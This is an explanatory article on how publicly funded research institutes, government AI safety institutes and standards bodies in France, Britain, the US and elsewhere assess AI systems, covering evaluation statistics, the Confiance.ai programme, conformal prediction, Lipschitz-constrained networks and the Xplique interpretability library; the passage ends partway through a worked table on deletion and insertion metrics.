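# Publicly funded applied research institutes and AI assurance outside the frontier labs

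## The institutes and what AI assurance means

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements for its use. The practice comes from older branches of engineering. Before a new type of brake is fitted to a train, engineers write down what it must do, test it against those requirements, and give the results to someone who had no part in the design to check. AI assurance applies this practice to software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data, so engineers cannot tell from the code whether it meets the requirements.

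Much of this work happens inside frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models are called frontier models, and a model loses that label once enough better ones exist.

Three kinds of public body also do AI assurance. Applied research institutes, partly funded by the state, turn research into methods and tools for industry. Government AI safety and security institutes test advanced models and advise officials on what they find. Standards and measurement bodies write technical rules and maintain test methods for others to use. None of them builds frontier models, which raises the question of what a public body can establish about a system it did not build and may be unable to inspect or afford to run.

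### A claim and its evidence

Suppose a railway wants to buy a camera system that spots people on the track. The claim that the system is safe is too vague to test. The railway needs a more specific claim, such as that the detector misses at most one person in a thousand in daylight and dry weather, at distances up to 200 metres.

The obvious evidence is a trial on images of people on tracks. If a detector misses a fraction p of people, the probability that it misses no one in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is no higher than 0.001, the tester needs that probability to be 5% or less when p is 0.001, which takes 2,995 cases with no misses. If the detector misses one person, the trial needs about 4,700 cases. The cases must also be independent, and 3,000 frames from one afternoon's video are closer to one case than to 3,000. The railway also needs evidence that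 the images resemble its own tracks and seasons, that the people who labelled them made few mistakes, and that the trial used the same software version as the train. The claim excludes fog, so the railway needs some other way to handle it.

A repeatable test like this one, with a defined scoring rule, is an evaluation. Interpretability methods explain a model's output from its inputs or internal computations, and can reveal faults that a good score hides. For example, a detector that has only learned to find orange vests scores perfectly if every person in the test images is a track worker wearing one. Analyzing which pixels drive the output would expose this. How far such an analysis can go depends on the tester's access to the model. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access adds the model's parameters and internal activations, the intermediate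 numbers it computes before producing an output.

In the last step, certification, an outside body compares the evidence with a published standard and, if the evidence meets it, issues a certificate that a buyer or regulator can rely on without repeating the tests. Any weakness in the standard or the tests also makes the certificate less reliable.

### The French IRTs

France has an unusually well-documented type of applied research institute, the *institut de recherche technologique* (IRT), in which public laboratories and companies share staff, costs and results. The IRTs came out of a public investment programme that a commission led by former prime ministers Alain Juppé and Michel Rocard proposed in November 2009. An amending finance law of 9 March 2010 authorised the funding. The programme put 35 billion euros into areas such as higher education and research, according to the French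 government's *Rapport relatif à la mise en œuvre et au suivi des investissements*, an annex to the 2011 budget. The IRTs had a fund of 2 billion euros, according to *IRT / instituts de recherche technologique*, a 2017 leaflet from the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur, de la Recherche et de l'Innovation.

ANR, France's national research funding agency, set the terms for the institutes in its call for projects, *Instituts de recherche technologique* (2010). It planned for four to six institutes, but there were eight by October 2016, according to the French government's *Forum des IRT 2016* (2016). Each had to be a separate legal entity, not just an agreement between partners. ANR suggested a company, a foundation for scientific cooperation or a public interest grouping. Public and private partners were to draw up a joint research roadmap, with programmes running five to ten years, and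 to divide votes roughly in proportion to their funding.

ANR's *Règlement relatif aux modalités d'attribution des aides* (2010) required the state's contribution to stay below half of an institute's spending over each period of three accounting years. An institute that spent 60 million euros in three years therefore had to find at least 30 million elsewhere. Research money from public bodies such as the CNRS counted as part of the state's contribution, so an institute could not use it to fill the other half. Tax credits did not count towards the state's contribution, and neither did fees that the state paid for services bought on the open market. Regions and European funds could supply some of the rest, but ANR wanted a significant part to come from companies, including at least 30% of capital spending in each three-year period.

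Companies could contribute by lending staff. If a carmaker lends an engineer to an IRT, the engineer counts as part of the carmaker's contribution and may stay on its payroll throughout. Public laboratories lend researchers in a similar way. Lent staff do not count as subcontractors as long as they work under the institute's authority. A core of permanent staff runs the institute's programmes.

Access to the results was harder to settle, because European state aid law limits government funding of one company's private research. ANR therefore divided the work into two categories. In pre-competitive research, no company may have privileged access to the results, and the public money is not state aid. If a company does get privileged access, the research counts as competitive and European subsidy limits apply. A partner company gets first refusal on commercial use of intellectual property from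 a programme it helped fund, on terms it negotiates with the institute. If the company does not act within a reasonable time, the institute may offer the rights to someone else.

This arrangement is useful for assurance because partner companies bring their real data, their real components and the engineers who know where those components tend to fail. But the same companies help choose what the institute studies, and although an IRT is well placed to find out whether a partner's detector works, it is much less free to announce that it doesn't.

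ANR also included contributions to technical standards among the seven headings under which IRTs report each year, and this turned out to matter for AI. IRT SystemX (2025), the institute most involved in the field, works for the aerospace, automotive, energy and defence industries. It led Confiance.ai, a national programme on trustworthy industrial AI, and takes part in French, European and international standards committees.

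### Government institutes

Britain's institute came first. In April 2023 the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* gives the institute's task as testing "the safety of emerging types of AI". In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter written the same day, technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The phrase is odd for a public body's mission but fairly exact. It commits the institute to finding out what new models can do before others learn it through bad experience, and it does not commit anyone to stopping a release. The UK government's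 *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) likewise promised careful testing of new types of AI, fundamental research, and results that the rest of the world could use.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates the change to January and attributes it to a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The institute is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no separate legal existence and no power to regulate. It advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits, and this access depends on agreements with the developers.

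The American body is on its third name. It too began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers. The second change resulted from an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. Donald Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026, and the White House announced it in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). By early November, when ABC News published the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

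According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour, tracks international competition, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". This last duty is in tension with evaluating the industry's products. The centre can still measure them honestly, but readers of its results will want to see the method.

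France took another route. On 31 January 2025 it launched INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, under two parts of the administration: the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, and the DGE, the economics ministry's directorate for enterprise. INESIA joins up four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
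- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory;
- PEReN, a government centre of expertise on the regulation of digital platforms.

It has no legal personality. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an interview with the director of Inria's AI programme, Fabien Le Voyer, presents it as an advantage that the state created no new entity and that the members work to a common strategy. But without legal personality it cannot sign contracts, so any agreement with a developer on access to a model has to go through one of the members or a ministry.

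Le Voyer also points to a larger difference from the British and American institutes. INESIA works within a regulatory framework, the EU's AI Act, and covers every kind of AI system the Act regulates, advanced or not. He mentions in particular Articles 8 to 15, which set requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. A system that scores job applications is therefore as much a part of INESIA's remit as a chatbot is. LNE (2025) lists INESIA's missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation.

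Research funding followed in October 2026, when Inria launched a 13.5 million euro programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, 2026). According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence in AI security instead.

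Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already handled software security. Several ministries steer the institute. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a publicly funded research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Being part of a university makes it a different kind of organisation from the British and American institutes, though it does much the same testing.

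At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link these bodies. The encyclopaedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union as members; LNE adds Kenya. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, having dropped "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes did.

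### Standards and measurement bodies

NIST is much older than the centre inside it. Congress founded it in 1901 to keep the country's weights and measures. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, describes NIST's work as advancing measurement science, standards and technology for the benefit of American industry. In AI, NIST does research and testing and writes guidelines, the best known of which is a voluntary framework for managing risk. Its landing page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has used the new vocabulary since the day after the executive order, although the framework still has "AI" in its title.

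Much of a measurement body's work is dull but necessary. NIST's recent publications include AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, on monitoring systems after deployment. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they assume when they analyse their results. This can help explain why two laboratories report different scores for the same AI model.

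LNE, the French counterpart, also dates from 1901. It tests and certifies many kinds of products, and reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over about fifteen years, in language processing, image processing and robotics. Few public bodies have evaluated AI systems for so long, but most of these evaluations predate today's general-purpose models.

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write European standards for AI. Its members are mostly experts whom companies, institutes and public bodies send and pay for. JTC 21 matters because its standards can become harmonised standards under EU law. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a product made to that standard meets the corresponding requirements.

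The families overlap a good deal. LNE belongs to INESIA, CAISI is part of NIST, and SystemX engineers help write the European standards.

| Body | Founded | Legal form | Parent body | Mandate | Main users | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRTs (such as SystemX) | Programme dates from 2010 | Separate legal persons: companies, foundations or public interest groupings | None; public and private partners govern jointly | Industrial research, technology transfer, training | Partner companies and their suppliers | Engineering methods, software tools, input to standards |
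| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | Directorate of a ministry | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Understand the risks of advanced AI and test ways to reduce them | UK and allied governments, developers | Model evaluations, research, the Inspect evaluation software |
| CAISSI (US) | November 2023; present name 2026 | Centre within a federal agency | NIST | National-security evaluations, contact with industry, voluntary standards | Federal agencies, US developers | Model assessments, guidance documents |
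| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | Coordination without legal personality | SGDSN and DGE | Evaluate models, secure advanced ones, support regulation | French ministries and regulators | Metrics, test protocols, French-language benchmarks |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Unit within a public agency | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods and guidance | Ministries, Japanese companies | Guides to evaluation and adversarial testing |
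| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | University research centre | Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing and safe deployment | Singapore's government, partner institutes | Research, joint multilingual tests |
| NIST (US) | 1901 | Federal agency | Department of Commerce | Measurement science and standards | US industry, federal agencies | Risk framework, guidelines, test methods |
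| LNE (France) | 1901 | Public industrial and commercial establishment | Ministry responsible for industry | Measurement, testing, certification | Manufacturers, regulators | Test reports, certificates |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | 2021 | Joint committee of two private associations | CEN and CENELEC | European standards for AI | Companies under the AI Act, certifiers | European standards |

### Components and general-purpose models

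SystemX and AISI generally test different things. The railway camera is typical of what an industrial institute tests. It is an AI component with one job, inside a larger machine, in surroundings that somebody has described in advance. Existing safety rules for aircraft, trains and factories give the tester a starting point for how often a part may fail. The component's owner is usually a partner in the project, so white-box access is easy to arrange. IRT SystemX describes the critical systems it works on as leaving "no room for error", so the evidence must show that failures are rare under known conditions.

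Nobody can write down all the conditions of use of a general-purpose model, because the same model drafts letters, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, and some users try to make it misbehave. Governments, through AISI and CAISSI, also ask whether a model could help somebody break into a network or make a pathogen. They would ask this even if the model never made a mistake, since a more capable model may be more worrying.

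A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a test network, the tester knows only that it failed with these instructions, these tools and this much computing time, and a more skilful user might get further. The arithmetic of the railway example does not apply, because it assumes that the test cases resemble the conditions of use, and here an attacker chooses those conditions. Methods for this sort of question are still being developed. CAISSI has published a draft on how to evaluate "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

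So there are good reasons for the division of labour, but it is getting harder to maintain. SystemX has started projects on large language models and generative AI because its partners now want to build with them. Suppose a train manufacturer builds a maintenance assistant on a frontier model that it accesses over the internet. The manufacturer can write a precise claim about the assistant, and an IRT can test that claim much as it would test the camera. But the underlying model belongs to a frontier lab, and neither the manufacturer nor the IRT can inspect it. If the lab changes the model next month, the test results will describe an earlier version of the assistant.

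## Applied research institutes and industrial AI

The French programme Confiance.ai is a good example of how companies and public laboratories turn an industrial problem into a tool that anyone can use. IRT SystemX led the programme from January 2021 until it ended in September 2024, with a budget of 45 million euros over a planned four years. The 13 founding members were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research institutes (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and SystemX itself). Start-ups, laboratories and other companies joined later, many through open calls, bringing the total to nearly fifty. Public money came from France 2030, the government's investment plan.

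### From a company's problem to a shared tool

The partners started from problems that individual partners already had. The press release *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021) lists the first six: understanding a scene from a camera, inspecting welds, forecasting demand for liquid air, interpreting aerial photographs, visual inspection in industry, and collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft. The programme spent its first year surveying existing methods and tools, according to its closing white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024). Engineers then tried methods on the use cases and developed new components and guidelines. Eleven laboratories worked on the harder scientific questions, mostly through doctoral theses.

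Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles stored outdoors. The company had trained its counting model mainly on sunny daytime images, and the counts got worse at night and in the rain. IRT SystemX wrote NeuralDE, a software library that removes raindrops and snowflakes from images and makes night images look like day before they reach the model. This avoided having to collect and label thousands of bad-weather images and retrain the model. NeuralDE halved the night-time counting error and raised accuracy above 98%, according to IRT SystemX, and Air Liquide now runs it in production.

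This approach is worth sharing because nothing in it is specific to gas bottles, but the evidence for it is harder to share. Software that turns night into day can also erase an object or invent one. Such an error matters little in a bottle count, but on the railway camera from the previous section, the software could remove a person along with the rain. A railway that adopted NeuralDE would get a working tool but would still have to do nearly all the testing itself.

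Renault already had an AI system that could inspect welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially on critical welds. According to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024), partners used the programme's components to evaluate the system's robustness, explain its outputs and monitor it. This was the first end-to-end evaluation of the programme's method.

That method adapts ordinary systems engineering to machine learning. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) sets out a version of it in the shape of a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers describe every foreseeable operating condition, including rare ones, and work out which of them the AI component must handle. They call this set the operational design domain. They then collect data to cover the domain, train the model, and check its performance,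 its robustness and how much of the domain the tests covered. In the second V, they put the model on the hardware it will run on, such as a computer aboard an aircraft, repeat the tests, and add checks on speed, memory and power. Thales states that engineers can establish a system's validity only for its operating domain, so the whole process depends on how they define that domain in the first step.

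### What became public

On 7 March 2024 the partners opened the method and a catalogue of tools to outside scientists and companies. The catalogue had more than 60 software components, about 30 of which the programme had developed, and there were 120 published documents. The partners were due to get a first version by the end of 2021, about two years before outsiders.

Research software often decays once its funding ends, because nobody is responsible for maintaining it. To prevent this, six of the founders (Air Liquide, SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales) spent a year setting up a successor, again with support from France 2030. In September 2025 it became the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit based in Brussels. The association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports an initial portfolio of more than 130 guidelines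 and 50 tools, and more than 30 member organisations. The association publishes the method and the software under open-source licences, and its members share the cost of maintaining them.

Most of the evidence that the tools are used comes from SystemX. Besides Air Liquide, it names Naval Group and Valeo, which have built DQM, a library for measuring data quality, into their engineering methods. Thales and Safran have tested DebiAI, which looks for biases in datasets. TADkit, a set of tools for detecting anomalies in time series, is at technology readiness level 3 of 9, an experimental proof of concept. All these companies are founding members, so this is decent evidence that the tools suit the companies that shaped them, but little evidence that they would suit others.

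The partners published no list of what they kept private, so that is harder to establish. Their announcements cover methods, guidelines and software, but not the companies' trained models or test records. The partners ran their tests inside their own engineering systems. Some of the follow-on work is commercial. ActuIA, a French trade publication, reported that Airbus Protect was already offering compliance tools and Sopra Steria was offering help with industrial deployment, and that a planned start-up would sell software for governing AI components. An outsider can therefore read the method and run many of the tools, but cannot check how well Renault's weld-inspection system performed.

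The association's open competition on weld inspection, which used a dataset from a large European carmaker, is a partial exception. Over a few months and more than a thousand submissions, the best "trust score" rose from 30 to 85. The carmaker chose the qualities and metrics behind the score, so it measures progress towards that company's requirements, not a failure rate. Another company might weight the same results differently.

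### DEEL and the certification problem

Confiance.ai drew on DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), an older and more mathematical project. According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project*, work began in Toulouse on 28 September 2018 and in Quebec on 15 May 2019. The Canadian partners were CRIAQ, an aerospace research consortium, and IVADO, a data science institute in Montreal. DEEL produced five open-source libraries, including Xplique, which is used to explain model outputs. It also released LARD, a dataset for detecting runways during landing, with more than 17,000 synthetic images and 1,800 annotated pictures from real landings.

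*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) presents a DEEL working group's analysis of the obstacles to certifying machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars. The group's members came from companies such as Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental and the railway operator SNCF, and from the French defence procurement agency. They explained that certification practices were developed for conventional software, whose behaviour is determined by instructions that engineers can read, whereas a trained model's behaviour is determined by data through a partly random training process.

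The group identified seven main challenges:

- estimating the probability of failure;
- keeping the whole system safe when the model fails;
- specifying what the model should do;
- obtaining good and representative data;
- explaining outputs;
- robustness to changes in the input;
- verifying that the model meets its requirements.

The paper considers only models that learn from labelled examples and finish training before they enter service, and it leaves out cybersecurity. Even within that scope, it mainly sets out open problems and describes its results as preliminary. Two of DEEL's libraries address some of these problems, PUNCC for uncertainty and deel-lip for robustness. Both offer mathematical guarantees, and the conditions attached to those guarantees show fairly precisely where the industrial approach stops working.

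### Conformal prediction

A forecast of tomorrow's gas demand is more useful with a margin of error. Conformal prediction can add one to any model's forecasts without knowledge of how the model works. *PUNCC* (Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux, 2023) describes a library that implements several versions of the method. The simplest version needs calibration data, meaning cases with known answers that the model did not train on.

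Suppose the calibration set contains 999 past days. For each day, the engineer runs the forecast and records how far it was from actual demand. This error is the nonconformity score. The user then picks an acceptable error rate α, here 10%. With n calibration points, the threshold is the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the scores, which is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up if necessary, when they are sorted from smallest to largest. Here that is 0.9 × 1,000, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 12 tonnes, tomorrow's interval is the forecast plus or minus 12 tonnes.

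The proof is short. Add tomorrow's still unknown error to the 999 known ones, which makes 1,000. If tomorrow is no different in kind from the calibration days, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, from 1st to 1,000th. The interval contains the true demand whenever the error ranks 900th or better, and the probability of that is 900 in 1,000. In general,

P(true answer lies in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − α.

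The guarantee holds for a good model and for a terrible one. The terrible model just gets very wide intervals.

The phrase "no different in kind" refers to a formal assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this assumption, but gas demand in a cold winter does not if the calibration year was mild. PUNCC includes methods designed for time series, but they need further assumptions.

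The 90% is also an average over all inputs. Suppose four days in five are ordinary and the intervals cover 95% of them, but only 70% of the remaining days, which fall around holidays. The average is still 90%, so the guarantee holds, even though the forecast is least reliable when the operator most needs it. Mendil and colleagues show this effect in their example on Australian electricity data, where the misses cluster in certain periods.

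Very low error rates are another difficulty. For an error rate of one in a thousand with 999 calibration points, the rule puts the threshold at position 0.999 × 1,000 = 999, which is the largest error. With fewer calibration points, there is no finite threshold. An interval as wide as the largest recorded error may be valid but useless for planning gas deliveries.

PUNCC is free to use under the permissive MIT licence. Its developers used an early version on gas demand data from Air Liquide. *TorchCP* (2024), a paper from the developers of a rival library, describes PUNCC as struggling with modern deep learning. They have an obvious interest in the comparison, and PUNCC works with the main deep learning frameworks. Its public repository, *Puncc*, includes tutorials on object detection and on classifying text with a pretrained language model.

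### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A small, carefully chosen change to an image, often invisible to a person, can make an image classifier give a different answer. Testers can search for such changes, but failing to find one does not prove that none exist. The deel-lip library instead helps engineers build networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

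|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ for all inputs x and z.

The distance on the right is Euclidean. For an image, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

If a classifier picks the class with the highest score and every score is 1-Lipschitz, changing an image by a distance d changes each score by at most d. Suppose "person" scores 1.3 on some image and the runner-up, "signpost", scores 0.5, a margin of 0.8. After the change, "person" has lost at most d and any other class has gained at most d, so "person" still leads by at least 0.8 − 2d. No change smaller than 0.4, half the margin, can therefore alter the answer. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) give this half-margin bound in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* for the networks that deel-lip was built to train.

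The factor of two depends on what the engineer constrains. If the vector of all the scores is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2, or about 0.57 in this example. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, derives the general formula. The smaller divisor does not make the second design better, because the two constraints lead to different networks with different margins.

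Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but it is rarely useful. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known. A faster alternative is to multiply together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch distances. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million, and a margin of 0.8 certifies a radius of less than a millionth. With deel-lip, engineers constrain the layers during training so that none stretches distances. Computing the certificate then takes one subtraction and one division.

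*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) showed that the Lipschitz constraint itself does not limit which classifications are possible, although critics have argued that 1-Lipschitz networks are too limited to be accurate. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves every decision unchanged. This also shrinks the margins, so it adds no robustness. Robustness has to come from training, where it competes with accuracy. By adjusting the training objective, the team reached 88.2% accuracy with a small constrained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

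Before relying on one of these certificates, an assessor should check how the network was built. For convolutional layers, the standard layers for processing images, Serrurier and colleagues used an estimate that worked well in their experiments but that they acknowledge is not a strict upper bound, so a proof that uses it is incomplete. The certificate also guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same for nearby images, so a certified network can still give the same wrong answer for an image and every image near it.

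The certificate covers only images very near the original. In a black-and-white image of 400 by 400 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.001 moves the image by a distance of 0.4, which is the whole radius in the example. A passing cloud changes the image far more than that. The certificate is good protection against tiny adversarial changes, but it does not cover fog.

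### A German catalogue and a Luxembourg chatbot

Elsewhere in Europe, applied research institutes have concentrated less on proofs. In 2021 Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied AI research, published an assessment catalogue, a structured guide for developers and assessors that covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. For each area, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets criteria, records the measures taken and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The catalogue is much broader than PUNCC or deel-lip, and includes questions that cannot be settled by a mathematical proof, such as whether users know they are talking to a machine. But much more depends on the assessor's judgement, and two competent assessors could disagree. Fraunhofer IAIS has also worked with Germany's standards institute and its federal cybersecurity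 office on test procedures for AI, in a project called Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI").

The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) tested a system much closer to today's general-purpose models. From June 2025 to March 2026, it worked with Banque Internationale à Luxembourg (BIL) to evaluate conversational AI for customers. BIL launched its assistant, Berry, in December 2025. The researchers used LIST's own testing platform to assess fairness, robustness and service quality. All testing took place on the bank's own systems, and the researchers had no access to customers' conversations or data.

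BIL (2026) reported no significant discriminatory behaviour, some minor variations, and safeguards that held up against adversarial testing in several languages. It attributed users' frustration mainly to their situation or to expectations that the service did not meet, and found that the assistant's tone stayed professional. BIL's announcement does not give the number of tests, the size of the variations or the threshold for "significant". The project may well have been rigorous, and BIL says it helped to improve the assistant, but it is thin public evidence because outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge how hard the researchers tried to break the safeguards. The project was possible only under confidentiality terms, which limited what it could tell other banks.

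### General-purpose models

All of this work depends on knowing what the system is for. The method in Confiance.ai starts with an operating domain, conformal prediction needs calibration cases that resemble future ones, and a Lipschitz certificate needs a meaningful distance between inputs. A general-purpose model satisfies none of these conditions by default. The closing white paper of Confiance.ai also states that generative AI was outside the programme's scope, but that some results still apply, including work on image generation and one use case on language.

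Conformal prediction has the best chance of carrying over, because it needs only the model's outputs. Suppose the train manufacturer's maintenance assistant, which is built on a frontier model, reads a technician's report and chooses among 60 fault codes. The manufacturer can calibrate it on 999 old reports with known faults and have it return a short list of codes that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. Black-box access is enough if the developer's interface returns a score for each code. Without scores, the manufacturer can ask the model the same question many times and count how often each code comes up.

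If the developer changes the model, the old threshold no longer applies. If the manufacturer knows about the change, it can compute a new threshold by running the same 999 reports through the new version, which takes little work because the correct answers are already known. Technicians may also start writing their reports differently once they get used to the assistant, and then the old reports no longer resemble the new ones.

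The method gets weaker as the task becomes more open-ended. If a technician asks why a compressor keeps overheating, there is no fixed list of answers to compare with the threshold. Experts or another model could score whole answers, but then the guarantee applies to those scores and is only as reliable as the scorer. A public chatbot also has no stable population of questions to sample from. And a 90% guarantee on last month's ordinary questions does not protect against an attacker, who chooses which questions to ask.

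Lipschitz certificates transfer much less well. An engineer has to impose the constraint during training and cannot add it to a finished frontier model, even with full white-box access. The distance between two texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing, while adding the word "not" reverses an instruction, so a guarantee that small changes never alter the answer would sometimes guarantee the wrong behaviour.

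An applied research institute can reliably assess a product built on a frontier model if the product has a narrow task and the institute can retest it after each change. It cannot learn much about the model itself with these methods. Assessing the product may be enough for industrial buyers, since a railway, for example, does not need to know what a chemist could do with the model.

SystemX's next project, Trust in AI Systems (CSIA), also focuses on products. IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced it on 26 June 2026. The project will run for 48 months and extend the Confiance.ai method to generative AI and to hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with physical models or explicit rules. The industrial partners are Naval Group, Octopize, Safenai, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales, and the academic partners are the aerospace research centre ONERA, Paris-Saclay University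 and SystemX. The partners plan around ten use cases, new tools for robustness, uncertainty and monitoring, and a technical way to specify a system's operating domain and intended purpose. They also want the results to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

Three of the use cases are public. One is a support tool that shows air traffic controllers arrival and departure sequences, and another generates routes for ships. The third, a chatbot for querying historical flight data, is the only one built on language models. It is a sensible place to start because many of its answers can be checked against records, such as the number of flights that landed late on a certain day. It is also about as similar to the railway camera as a chatbot can be. CSIA runs until mid-2030, and by then the partners will probably have changed the chatbot's language model several times.

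## Interpretability libraries built with public money

DEEL's researchers wrote Xplique, a free Python library, to help engineers find faults in models, such as a railway detector responding to orange vests instead of people. *Xplique* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes tools for models that process images, tables and time series. Most of the authors worked at IRT Saint Exupéry or at ANITI, the AI institute in Toulouse, and three were at the railway operator SNCF. French and American public grants, including one from the US Office of Naval Research, paid for the work, and Google supplied some of the computing hardware.

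Thomas Fel, the first author, reports in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), that Xplique had grown to implement methods from more than 50 papers and had over 500 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is roughly a bookmark, so it is evidence of interest more than of use.

### What Xplique contains

Most of Xplique's methods are attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to the model's output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. The first version of the library had more than 14 of these methods.

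Occlusion is the easiest method to follow. An engineer runs the railway detector on a photograph of a track worker and gets a score of 0.9 for "person". When the engineer covers the vest with a grey patch and runs the detector again, the score drops to 0.3, so the vest's importance is 0.6. Covering the other regions one at a time gives 0.2 for the head, 0.1 for the legs and 0 for the track. The vest is by far the brightest region on the heat map, which suggests that the detector may miss workers who aren't wearing one.

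Occlusion can miss important regions. If the detector could recognise the worker from either the vest or the head, covering just one would leave the score unchanged, and both would seem unimportant. Other methods, such as Sobol attribution, cover many random combinations of regions to catch these cases, but they require running the detector more times.

Gradient methods are faster because one backward pass through the network calculates how much a very small change in each pixel would change the score. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, and in large vision models it is also very noisy. Several methods in the library therefore average the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the image.

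Xplique's second module, feature visualisation, generates an image that makes a chosen neuron or group of neurons respond as strongly as possible. The program adjusts the pixels step by step, following the gradient. If the image for the "person" neurons were full of orange fabric, that would be a strong hint, but the engineer would still have to recognise the fabric.

An engineer can use the concept module to test a specific suspicion, such as that a model responds to orange clothing. The engineer collects images with and without orange clothing, and the library finds the direction in the model's activations that separates the two sets. It then measures how much the output changes along that direction. The test is fairly direct, but it only covers concepts that someone has thought to check.

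### Scoring an explanation

Different attribution methods often produce different heat maps for the same image, so Xplique also includes metrics for comparing them, including two common ones called deletion and insertion. For deletion, the engineer removes regions from the image, starting with the one the heat map ranks highest, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds regions back in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

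Suppose heat map A, from occlusion, ranks the regions vest, head, legs, track, and heat map B ranks them head, legs, vest, track. For simplicity, assume that each region adds its own amount to the score, whatever else is visible. With four equal steps, the area is a quarter of the sum of the five scores, counting the first and last at half their value.

| | Start | After 1 region | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
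|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Deletion, B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Insertion, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
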